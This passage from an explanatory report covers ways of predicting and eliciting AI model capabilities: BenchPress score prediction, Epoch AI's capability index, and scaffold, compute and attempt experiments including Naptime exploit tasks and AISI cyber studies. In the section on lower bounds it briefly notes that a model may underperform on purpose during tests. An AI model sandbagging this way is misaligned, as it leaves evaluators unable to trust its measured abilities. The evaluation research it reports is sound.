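The BenchPress method first puts the scores on a scale that suits averaging. A ten-point gain means more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle, because few questions are left to get right, so BenchPress replaces each percentage score $s$ with its logit, $\ln\frac{s}{100-s}$. Going from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 on this scale, while going from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5. BenchPress then standardises each benchmark, so that a score becomes the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average.

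The prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m\cdot} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{\cdot b} - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known scores, $\bar{x}_{m\cdot}$ is the model's average and $\bar{x}_{\cdot b}$ is the benchmark's. The last two terms, called a rank-2 factorisation, correct for models that are better at some kinds of test than others. Every model has a pair of numbers, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, and every benchmark has a pair, $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$. BenchPress fits these pairs to the known scores, with a small penalty on large values. It holds the benchmarks' pairs fixed while it solves for the models' pairs, then does the reverse, and repeats.

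Standardising has already set each benchmark's average to zero, so $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}_{\cdot b}$ are both zero and the prediction is just the model's own average plus the correction. Here is an invented example, which ignores the penalty. A target model is 1.2 standard deviations above average on a coding test and 0.4 above average on a maths test, so its own average is 0.8. That leaves +0.4 to explain on coding and −0.4 on maths. Suppose that other models' scores have given the coding test the pair (0.5, 0.5) and the maths test the pair (0.5, −0.3). The target's pair must then satisfy

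$$0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2 = 0.4, \qquad 0.5u_1 - 0.3u_2 = -0.4,$$

which gives $u_1 = -0.2$ and $u_2 = 1$. The target has never taken a third benchmark, whose pair is (0.5, 0.3). The correction there is $-0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.2$, so the prediction is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$ standard deviations above average. If logits on that benchmark average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the predicted logit is 1.6, or a score of about 83%. The model's average alone would have given about 80%. The extra three points come from the third benchmark's resemblance to the coding test, where this model is strong.

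BenchPress can't infer that a target model will succeed from a source model's success alone. Without the target's coding and maths results, there would be no average and no pair for the target, and the best guess would be a typical score for other models on the third benchmark. That guess would be the same for every untested model. Suppose that twenty models average 40% on a benchmark and a new source model scores 82%. The average, and so the guess for an untested target, rises to 42%. If the target does have other scores, the source's result can also change the benchmark's pair, but the effect on the prediction depends on the target's own scores.

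The choice of two numbers per model, rather than one or five, came from testing. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and tried to recover them with a related method, the error was lowest at rank 2. Rank 2 also had the lowest error, on the logit scale, when they predicted the 17 newest models using only older ones. They also examined small blocks of the table with no missing scores, and two factors explained over 90% of the variation in each. This second result is weaker than it sounds because one of the blocks has only six models. Six rows can vary in at most five independent ways, so two factors are bound to explain much of the variation.

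### How large the errors are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. The method also beat simple guesses on two tables built from other public collections, with median errors just under 3 points.

A median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The interval around a prediction had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, so a model predicted to score 60% would probably score between roughly 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often not to tell two strong ones apart. The predictions ranked pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of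 the time across all pairs, including near-ties.

The error seems to fall further if a tester can choose which benchmarks to run. With GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which mostly test reasoning and expert knowledge, the median error on the whole scorecard was 3.93 points. But this figure counts the five known scores as predictions with no error, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked these five benchmarks because they worked best on this same table. They state that the figure measures how well a few scores can reconstruct the current table and is not a forecast for new models.

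A third test is closer to the situation of someone with a new model. BenchPress predicted scores for each of 27 models released between early and late 2025, using only scores from earlier models and a few randomly chosen scores from the new model itself. With one score, the median error was 9.20 points, hardly better than guessing the average. With five it was 4.83, and with ten it was 2.57.

The last figure understates the typical error, because it again counts the revealed scores as errors of zero. xAI's Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. After ten of them become zeros, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the eleven that remain. Its reported error of 0.5 points is therefore almost useless as a measure of a typical prediction. The distortion is smaller with five revealed scores, so 4.83 is the more useful number. Most of the improvement comes from the target's own results,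 since the table of older models was the same size whether BenchPress was given one of the target's scores or ten.

Some of the prediction error comes from the public scores, which were measured with different prompts, reasoning budgets and scaffolds. Changing the scaffold alone can shift a score by more than 5 points, and predictions can't be much more precise than the scores they are based on. They also estimate the score that a developer or leaderboard would probably report, rather than the best performance anyone could get from the model.

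Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had GPT-5.5 predict the hidden scores from the target's known scores and five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points with the names of models and benchmarks removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.50 with the names visible. The names may have let GPT-5.5 use information from its training about each model's reputation, or even the leaderboard entry itself. A human expert's guess about an untested model may rely partly on the same kind of knowledge.

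### What makes the predictions fail

Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested sixteen possible causes, often by removing part of the table and measuring how much worse the predictions got. Eight clearly mattered.

Predictions were worse when the target model had few scores, and when no other model's results had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's across shared benchmarks. Low-scoring models and models without a reasoning mode were also harder to predict, as were new models when the table contained only much older ones.

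The other three causes concerned the benchmark. Predictions were worse when few models had been tested on it, when no other benchmark correlated closely with it, and when scores on it varied widely between models. The last condition is a problem for predicting breakthroughs, because scores vary widely when one model has just mastered a benchmark that others still fail.

Removing every other model by the target's developer did not clearly make the predictions worse, although on one of the two error measures the result only just missed the study's strict threshold. The most useful models for predicting a target are those that behave like it, whoever made them. This is a reason to be careful with the order of the four kinds of "elsewhere", since another laboratory's model with a nearly identical record may be a better guide to the target than a smaller model from the same laboratory.

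The method has no good way to handle a model unlike any other in the table. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) similarly found in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that predictions were reliable only for models that performed much like those used to fit the predictor. For a model stronger than all the others, Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend Ruan and colleagues' approach, which was designed to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. That approach did worse than Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method on their incomplete table, with a median error of 5.94 points even in its better version.

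High correlations between benchmarks can also arise by chance. In this table, scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, have a correlation of 0.99 with scores on WideSearch, a test of web research. Only five models had scores on both, all among the best of their time. With so few models, this is very weak evidence that professional work and web research require the same ability.

### One general ability or many

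Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, goes further than BenchPress and reduces each model to a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's number to its expected score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a number, so the index also depends on the model's own scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low number despite being very capable in its own field.

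A single number can summarize a model's capabilities only if benchmark scores rise and fall together, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* presents a principal component analysis of the index's data. The technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive and of similar size, so it reflects how well a model does across all the benchmarks.

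The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. In a 2024 study, a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 open models on twelve benchmarks, and an earlier study of 29 models found three factors. The number depends a good deal on which models and tests a study includes.

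Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks that share at least five models. A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models, and equals 1 when the orders are identical. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, 0.73 would mean that two randomly chosen models came out in the same order on both tests about 77% of the time. Benchmarks from the same category, such as maths or coding, were only about as strongly correlated as benchmarks from different categories.

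Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the tests in the data covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. If general ability explains 75% of the variation on each of two tests and unrelated factors explain the other 25%, the correlation between the tests is 0.75. Suppose that among recent models alone, the standard deviation of general ability is half as large. Its contribution to the variation then falls by three quarters, from 75 to about 19, while the unrelated part stays at 25, and the correlation drops to about 0.43. For people choosing between current models, 0.73 therefore probably overstates how well one test score predicts another.

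Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together only because customers want all of them and developers keep investing in each one.

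The deep and contingent explanations predict much the same benchmark scores, but they support very different inferences. Suppose a source model has just learned a new kind of task, and a target model has the same general score. If the deep explanation is right, the target can probably do the task too, because the task requires general ability. If the contingent explanation is right, it depends on whether the target's developer also trained it for the task. In terms of the transfer conditions, an equal general score is good evidence of shared causes of success only if the deep explanation is right.

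Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although such training might still improve performance elsewhere. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) gives another reason to take the contingent explanation seriously. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, it shows that a second factor like Claudiness can reflect how much each model has trained on the kind of task in the benchmark. Testing models on unusual tasks would show whether the general factor predicts the results, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

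### Prediction from one domain to another

Several studies have tried to estimate separate abilities instead of combining them. *Sloth* (Polo et al., 2025) predicts benchmark scores from latent skills, which are inferred from patterns in the scores rather than measured directly. Naming such skills raises the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Jo and Wilson assessed the same seven models differently depending on which theory of capability they used. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) found that the estimates can also be unreliable, depending on how many models are analyzed and how those models are distributed.

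*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (autumn 2026) directly tested whether evidence from one domain predicts ability in another. It deals with benchmarks so easy that the best models all get the same answers right. The researchers asked whether the way a model reaches a correct answer still reveals how capable it is. They took questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and kept only correct solutions. Another AI model then compared pairs of solutions, one by the model being evaluated and one by an earlier model, and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The researchers used these choices to estimate how well the evaluated model would do on harder questions.

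Across 16 models and four domains, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the study's ability scale, compared with 1.37 from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. This means the typical error was about 0.5 units instead of about 1.2.

The researchers then used solutions from one domain to predict ability in another, which worked in only one direction. Solutions to coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted maths and science ability about as well as maths and science solutions did. But the error in predicting coding ability was 0.14 using coding solutions, 1.59 using science solutions and 2.52 using maths solutions. Assuming the new model was average gave an error of 2.14, so the maths solutions were no help. Predictions of cybersecurity ability from maths and science solutions did not clearly beat that assumption either.

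People should therefore be slow to conclude that a model that is excellent at mathematics can work through a long software or security task. Inferring mathematical ability from success at such tasks looks safer. One possible reason is that coding and security tasks involve many steps and tool use, and so draw on more of a model's abilities. The researchers could not separate this explanation from others, such as the subject matter itself. In security, a small model can also be strong at one step and weak at the next, which an average across tasks would not show.

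The study also contains a clear case of under-attribution. It used judges and comparison models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of the first wave of reasoning models, released in early 2025. The estimates for the five reasoning models were 2 to 3 units too low, while those for three ordinary models from the same months were close. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only part of the error. The method was fitted to older models and had no way to represent what was new about the reasoning models.

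The judges were not especially careful, either. In one worked example, the judge preferred the solution with a longer derivation and missed a small mistake in it. Like BenchPress, the method still requires running the target, though it can extract more information from an easy test the target has already taken.

### High on the index, short of the standard at work

A high general score does not guarantee good work in a particular job. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

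Epoch AI's staff regularly do the tasks themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools, and human graders hold it to the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that benchmarks leave out much of this because they favour tasks that are easy to grade. In the previous round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each.

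Two models with the same general score can also perform quite differently on a particular set of tasks. The BenchPress errors allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. If 90% of predictions fall within about 13.5 points of the true score, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, then two models with the same predicted score will differ by 15 points or more about one time in five. Large gaps are more likely when there are few tasks. The October round had eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On a set of that size, a model that scores 40 points higher on five tasks and the same on the rest comes out about 18 points ahead overall.

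The two models at the top of the index got different scores on another test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. The figures are OpenAI's, and the comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard excluded the other nine from Fable's score because a fallback model was used on them.

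Narrower indexes help somewhat. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. The second comparison is more useful to a firm that wants a programming assistant. But Epoch AI's staff had no published index for their own work until they tested the models on it, and most firms are in the same position.

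### Typical scores and new abilities

A firm can use these methods to estimate roughly how its system would score on an established benchmark, if the system already has a few scores and resembles other models in the data. That can save money on testing. The estimate can also improve the starting figure in the scheduling example's calculation. Suppose a source scores 80% on a relevant benchmark. If the firm's own system has a predicted score of 78%, the firm has reason to start with a higher figure than it would if it knew only that the source came from another laboratory. If the predicted score is 35%, it should start with a lower one.

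When a capability has only just been shown, a statistical method has little or no data to fit. It can learn how one test relates to others only after many models have been tested on it, and by then the capability is no longer new. BenchPress's table leaves out any benchmark with scores from fewer than eight models. When OpenAI's internal model produced its First Proof solutions in February 2026, the mathematicians' own trials had covered two public models.

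Rare successes also hardly affect the usual measures of accuracy. If nineteen models score 0% on a benchmark of very hard problems and one scores 30%, a method that predicts 0% for every model has a median error of zero, even though it misses the only model that solved any of the problems. Even a correct average score doesn't show which problems a model solved. Two models that each solve three problems out of ten may have solved entirely different ones.

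The tables record what models scored under ordinary test conditions, so a model with a low predicted score might still score higher with a better scaffold or a larger budget. To learn what an attacker could get out of a model, safety evaluators have to test the same weights under different conditions.

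## Experiments on what the same model can be made to do

Two users of the same model can get very different results, depending on their prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budgets, number of attempts and any fine-tuning. Researchers have measured many of these differences by starting with the same model and varying these factors. Some changes have no effect, while others raise a score from near zero to perfect.

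### A failed test rerun with better tools

Google's Project Naptime used CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in 2024. In Meta's tests, each model received the source code of a flawed program and had to produce an input that would exploit the flaw, without writing out any reasoning or trying the input first. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

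Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought these rules made the tasks unrealistically hard, since human experts find flaws by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. They gave the models a tool for looking up parts of the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger that shows how the program reacts to an input, and an automatic check on whether the attack worked. Each attempt could run to 16 steps. These are the average scores, out of 1, on the buffer overflow tasks:

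| Model | Original rules, 1 attempt | Original rules, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Giving the models more attempts could not have replaced the tools. Under the original rules, all the successes in twenty attempts were partial. The benchmark gave half marks for an input whose length fell within a narrow range, and the GPT models varied their answers enough to hit that range by chance. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at about 0.50.

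The tools helped GPT-3.5 Turbo very little, probably because smaller models struggle to make a long chain of tool calls without a mistake. But the smaller models also had trouble with the prompt, which didn't tell them that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying that it did, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

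Their results on a second set of tasks, which involved crashing a program, are harder to interpret because part of the apparent gain came from the benchmark itself. Before they gave GPT-4 Turbo any tools, its score on a single attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.32 when they added software that detects memory errors more reliably. With Naptime and twenty attempts it reached 0.76, but some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. With that flaw removed, the score was 0.55, compared with 0.32 without Naptime.

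Earlier work had also found large gains after training, including outside security. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding, and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement as each one. By their estimates, most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

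### Prompts and tools

A prompt that greatly improves one model's score can make little difference to its successor's. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several base models, which have not yet gone through post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen1.5-7B scored 9.2% when the prompt only asked for a solution and 64.4% when it also told the model to reason step by step. The newer Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.2% without that instruction and 87.0% with it. It often wrote out its steps without being told to, so the instruction could add little. For Qwen3-4B, the instruction lowered the score from 89.6% to 84.9%.

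How much a tool helps depends on what else the model has. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Removing its file-editing tools changed the number of tasks it solved by at most one, and so did removing its command line instead. The model could presumably do most of the same work with whichever was left. Naptime's debugger helped more because it supplied information that the models had no other way to get.

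### Scaffolds, and the noise between identical runs

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold only once, but the same system can score differently from one run to the next. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, differed by up to 6 percentage points.

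Liu and Han therefore compared each change of scaffold with a simple rerun. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Among the 45 hardest tasks, two identical runs typically gave different results on 13%, as did two runs with the same model in different scaffolds. Two runs with different models gave different results on 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

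But some pairings of model and scaffold did matter. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of those 34 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. So a scaffold that helps one model may not help another.

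A poor connection between a scaffold and a test can lower scores far more. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with only a minimal adapter linking it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full adapter.

Other studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which used 100 programming tasks, the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models each study compared. The models in the first study scored within 5 points of one another in every scaffold, so switching models could not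 change the score much. A study that compares a strong model with a weak one will find that the model matters more.

The problem persists in newer models. *ShellBench* (November 2026) tested eleven current models in five scaffolds. In Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2%, 8.2 points below its average, and Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1%, 9.2 points below its average. Anyone who had tried them only in Claude Code would have underrated both. In another scaffold, OpenClaw, models typically scored within a point or two of what would be expected from their averages.

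It is not clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.73). When only full marks counted as success, the correlation was +0.16, close to no relationship.

### Computing budget

A larger budget is the easiest advantage for another user to copy, because it takes money and no particular skill. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what it buys. They work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They put six models from Anthropic and OpenAI into one simple scaffold and let them use far more tokens than tests usually allow:

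| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

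The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already high. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a limit about 600 times higher made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and medical advice has no such check. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

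The largest effects are in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. In a separate AISI study of simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

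Tests with a tight token budget miss success on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's task. It also estimated the length of security task, measured in skilled human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, the limit in AISI's earlier research, and about fourteen hours with 50 million. Anyone who had relied on the lower figure would have seriously underestimated what the models could do, even without misreading any result.

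### Number of attempts

If a system has a one in ten chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Real gains are often smaller because more attempts don't help with problems the system has no chance of solving.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts, because hard mathematics needs long, uninterrupted work.

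These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a user without an answer key still has to pick the right attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall. Programmers can also run tests to choose between attempts, but a patient has no similar way to choose between ten different pieces of medical advice.

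Models allowed to submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam gained 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was correct. Most of the larger gain depends on someone who already knows the answer, so it is weak evidence of what the models can do for a user who doesn't.

### Latent and absent abilities

All these changes can only bring out what the model already has in some form. Balasubramanian and colleagues call abilities that can be brought out this way latent, and those that need explicit training absent. In their results for two base models on GSM8K, the step-by-step instruction raised the score of Google's gemma-2-9B from 3.0% to 66.6%, so most of the ability was latent. The same instruction raised the smaller gemma-2-2B only from 5.8% to 13.3%. The post-trained version of the smaller model scored 60.3% with that instruction, so much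 of its ability seems to have come from post-training.

A finding that a model lacks an ability is always provisional, but a developer's full post-training goes far beyond the small amount of fine-tuning that Harding and Sharadin take as a sign of an existing ability. Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

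Letting an agent use more tokens does not always make up for what it lacks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to train other AI models. On easier targets, agents that used more tokens got better results. On harder targets, which required a strategy the agent did not start with, agents used the extra tokens to refine the strategy they had already chosen.

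Repeated success, even if rare, is one way to recognise a latent ability. McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts, which reduces the chance of counting a lucky guess. By this measure, newer models could reach more tasks than older ones on every benchmark in the analysis. Tests with small budgets can miss this progress.

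### Moving an ability from one model to another

In April 2026, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to transfer an ability from one model to another without training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that an ability corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a simple mapping can translate this direction from one model to another.

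To extract step-by-step reasoning, they ran a source model on a set of questions twice, once with the instruction to reason step by step and once without it. The direction is the average difference between the activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{\text{step}}(q_i) - h_{\text{direct}}(q_i)\right),$$

where $q_i$ is a question and $h$ stands for the activations at one layer. They then ran both the source and the target on the same questions and fitted a linear map $R$ between the main patterns in their activations. While the target writes its answer, the method adds a scaled version of $Rv$ to the activations at every layer. The target's weights do not change.

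Moving the direction from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B raised the smaller model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 8.0% to 20.1%. The smaller model scored nearly as high, 17.9%, when the prompt told it to reason step by step. On GSM8K, the transfer did worse than the prompt, at 56.0% against 64.4%. For this ability, then, the method mostly achieves what any user could achieve by adding a sentence to the prompt. More surprisingly, the transfer also worked between models from different developers. A direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised gemma-2-9B's score on GSM8K from 3.0% to 60.5%, close to the 66.6% that prompting achieved.

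In a second set of experiments, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to transfer one model's post-training gains in mathematics to another model. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after post-training, extracted the difference and applied it to the base version of Qwen3-14B. The larger model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The prompt cannot explain the increase, because every model already had the step-by-step instruction.

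That is higher than the 67.8% of the post-trained Qwen3-14B, but the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test, so the 14B model's score may understate its ability. The researchers left out the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive and limited the length of answers, and either choice could have lowered the score. The gain of 10 points over the base model does not depend on this comparison.

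The method did poorly on models that lacked much of the ability to begin with. A direction from the 9B model raised gemma-2-2B's GSM8K score only from 5.8% to 9.5%. The base version of gemma-3-4B rose from 15.5% to at most 17.4% on AGIEval Math, while the post-trained version scored 62.0%. Some scores fell, such as Qwen3-4B's, which dropped from 52.3% to 49.5% with one direction from Qwen3-14B. The researchers also had to tune the settings separately for each model and task, and a bad choice could make a model reason in Chinese instead of English.

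Transfers from small models to large ones usually worked better than the reverse. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a large model contains most of what a small one can do, along with abilities that the small one lacks the capacity for. If so, a small model's success is better evidence about a larger related model than a large model's success is about a smaller one. But the gemma results show that success in even a closely related model doesn't guarantee success in the target, because the method can only strengthen an ability the target already has in some form.

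### Lower bounds and the helper's share

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give only lower bounds on what a model can do, and that evaluators have no principled way of telling when they have got the most out of it. A model may learn a missing step from material in its prompt, so failing at each part of a task separately does not prove that it would fail at the whole task. It may also underperform on purpose.

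A score that stops rising as the budget grows is some evidence of a limit, and AISI is trying to identify the budget at which this happens. But the limit may come from the scaffold rather than the model, as McFadyen and colleagues warn about their own flat results. Few developers describe a serious attempt to find a model's limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers' reports on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the elicitation standard in the EU Code of Practice, and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentioned relevant measures.

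One objection to the lower-bound argument is that a success reached with heavy help is partly due to the helper. Suppose a program answers multiple-choice questions by guessing at random, without repeating a guess. If someone tells it after each guess whether it was right, it will answer every four-option question correctly within four tries. All the knowledge comes from the person giving feedback, so the success sets a lower bound only on what the program and the person can do together.

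The same goes for scaffolds, including those that academic teams built for First Proof. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say exactly how much the scaffold and the model each contributed to its results. Varying the two separately would show this. If a scaffold gives every model the same gain, the gain comes from the scaffold, while a lead that a model keeps in every scaffold comes from the model. A gain that appears only when a particular model and scaffold are used together comes from the combination. A difference no larger than the one between identical runs should not be attributed to the model or the scaffold.

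In Naptime's single-attempt results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 under the original rules. Switching only the model to GPT-4 Turbo raised the score by 0.01, and switching only to the Naptime scaffold raised it by 0.03. Making both changes raised it by 0.70. The separate gains add up to only 0.04, so the other 0.66 required the better model and the better scaffold together.

This joint part is why a single percentage for "the scaffold's contribution" can mislead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, defines the scaffold's share of the variation in scores as

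$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T},$$

where $SS_H$ is the variation due to the scaffold (or harness), $SS_{MH}$ is the variation due to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and $SS_T$ is the total. Applied to the same four Naptime scores, the formula gives the scaffold 67%. But if the joint part counted towards the model instead, the model would get 63%. Both figures describe the same experiment, so it is clearer to report the joint part separately.

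A user would have needed both GPT-4 Turbo and Naptime to count on the score of 0.71. Someone with GPT-4 Turbo and no tools would have scored 0.02 on these tasks, and someone with Naptime and GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored 0.04.

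## Repeat tests of announced results

When a laboratory announces a result, its customers may not be able to get the same weights, scaffold or budget. In several cases, an outside group later tried the same task or a similar one with the version people could buy or download. The public version usually did worse. But sometimes a better scaffold around a public model made up most of the difference within days, so the earlier test had understated what the model could do.

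### o3 before and after its release

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), this version scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize later estimated the cost per task at $26 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024.

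OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the same set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the medium setting, o3 returned no answer to seven tasks, which counted as wrong. Even if it had got all seven right, it would have scored only 60%.

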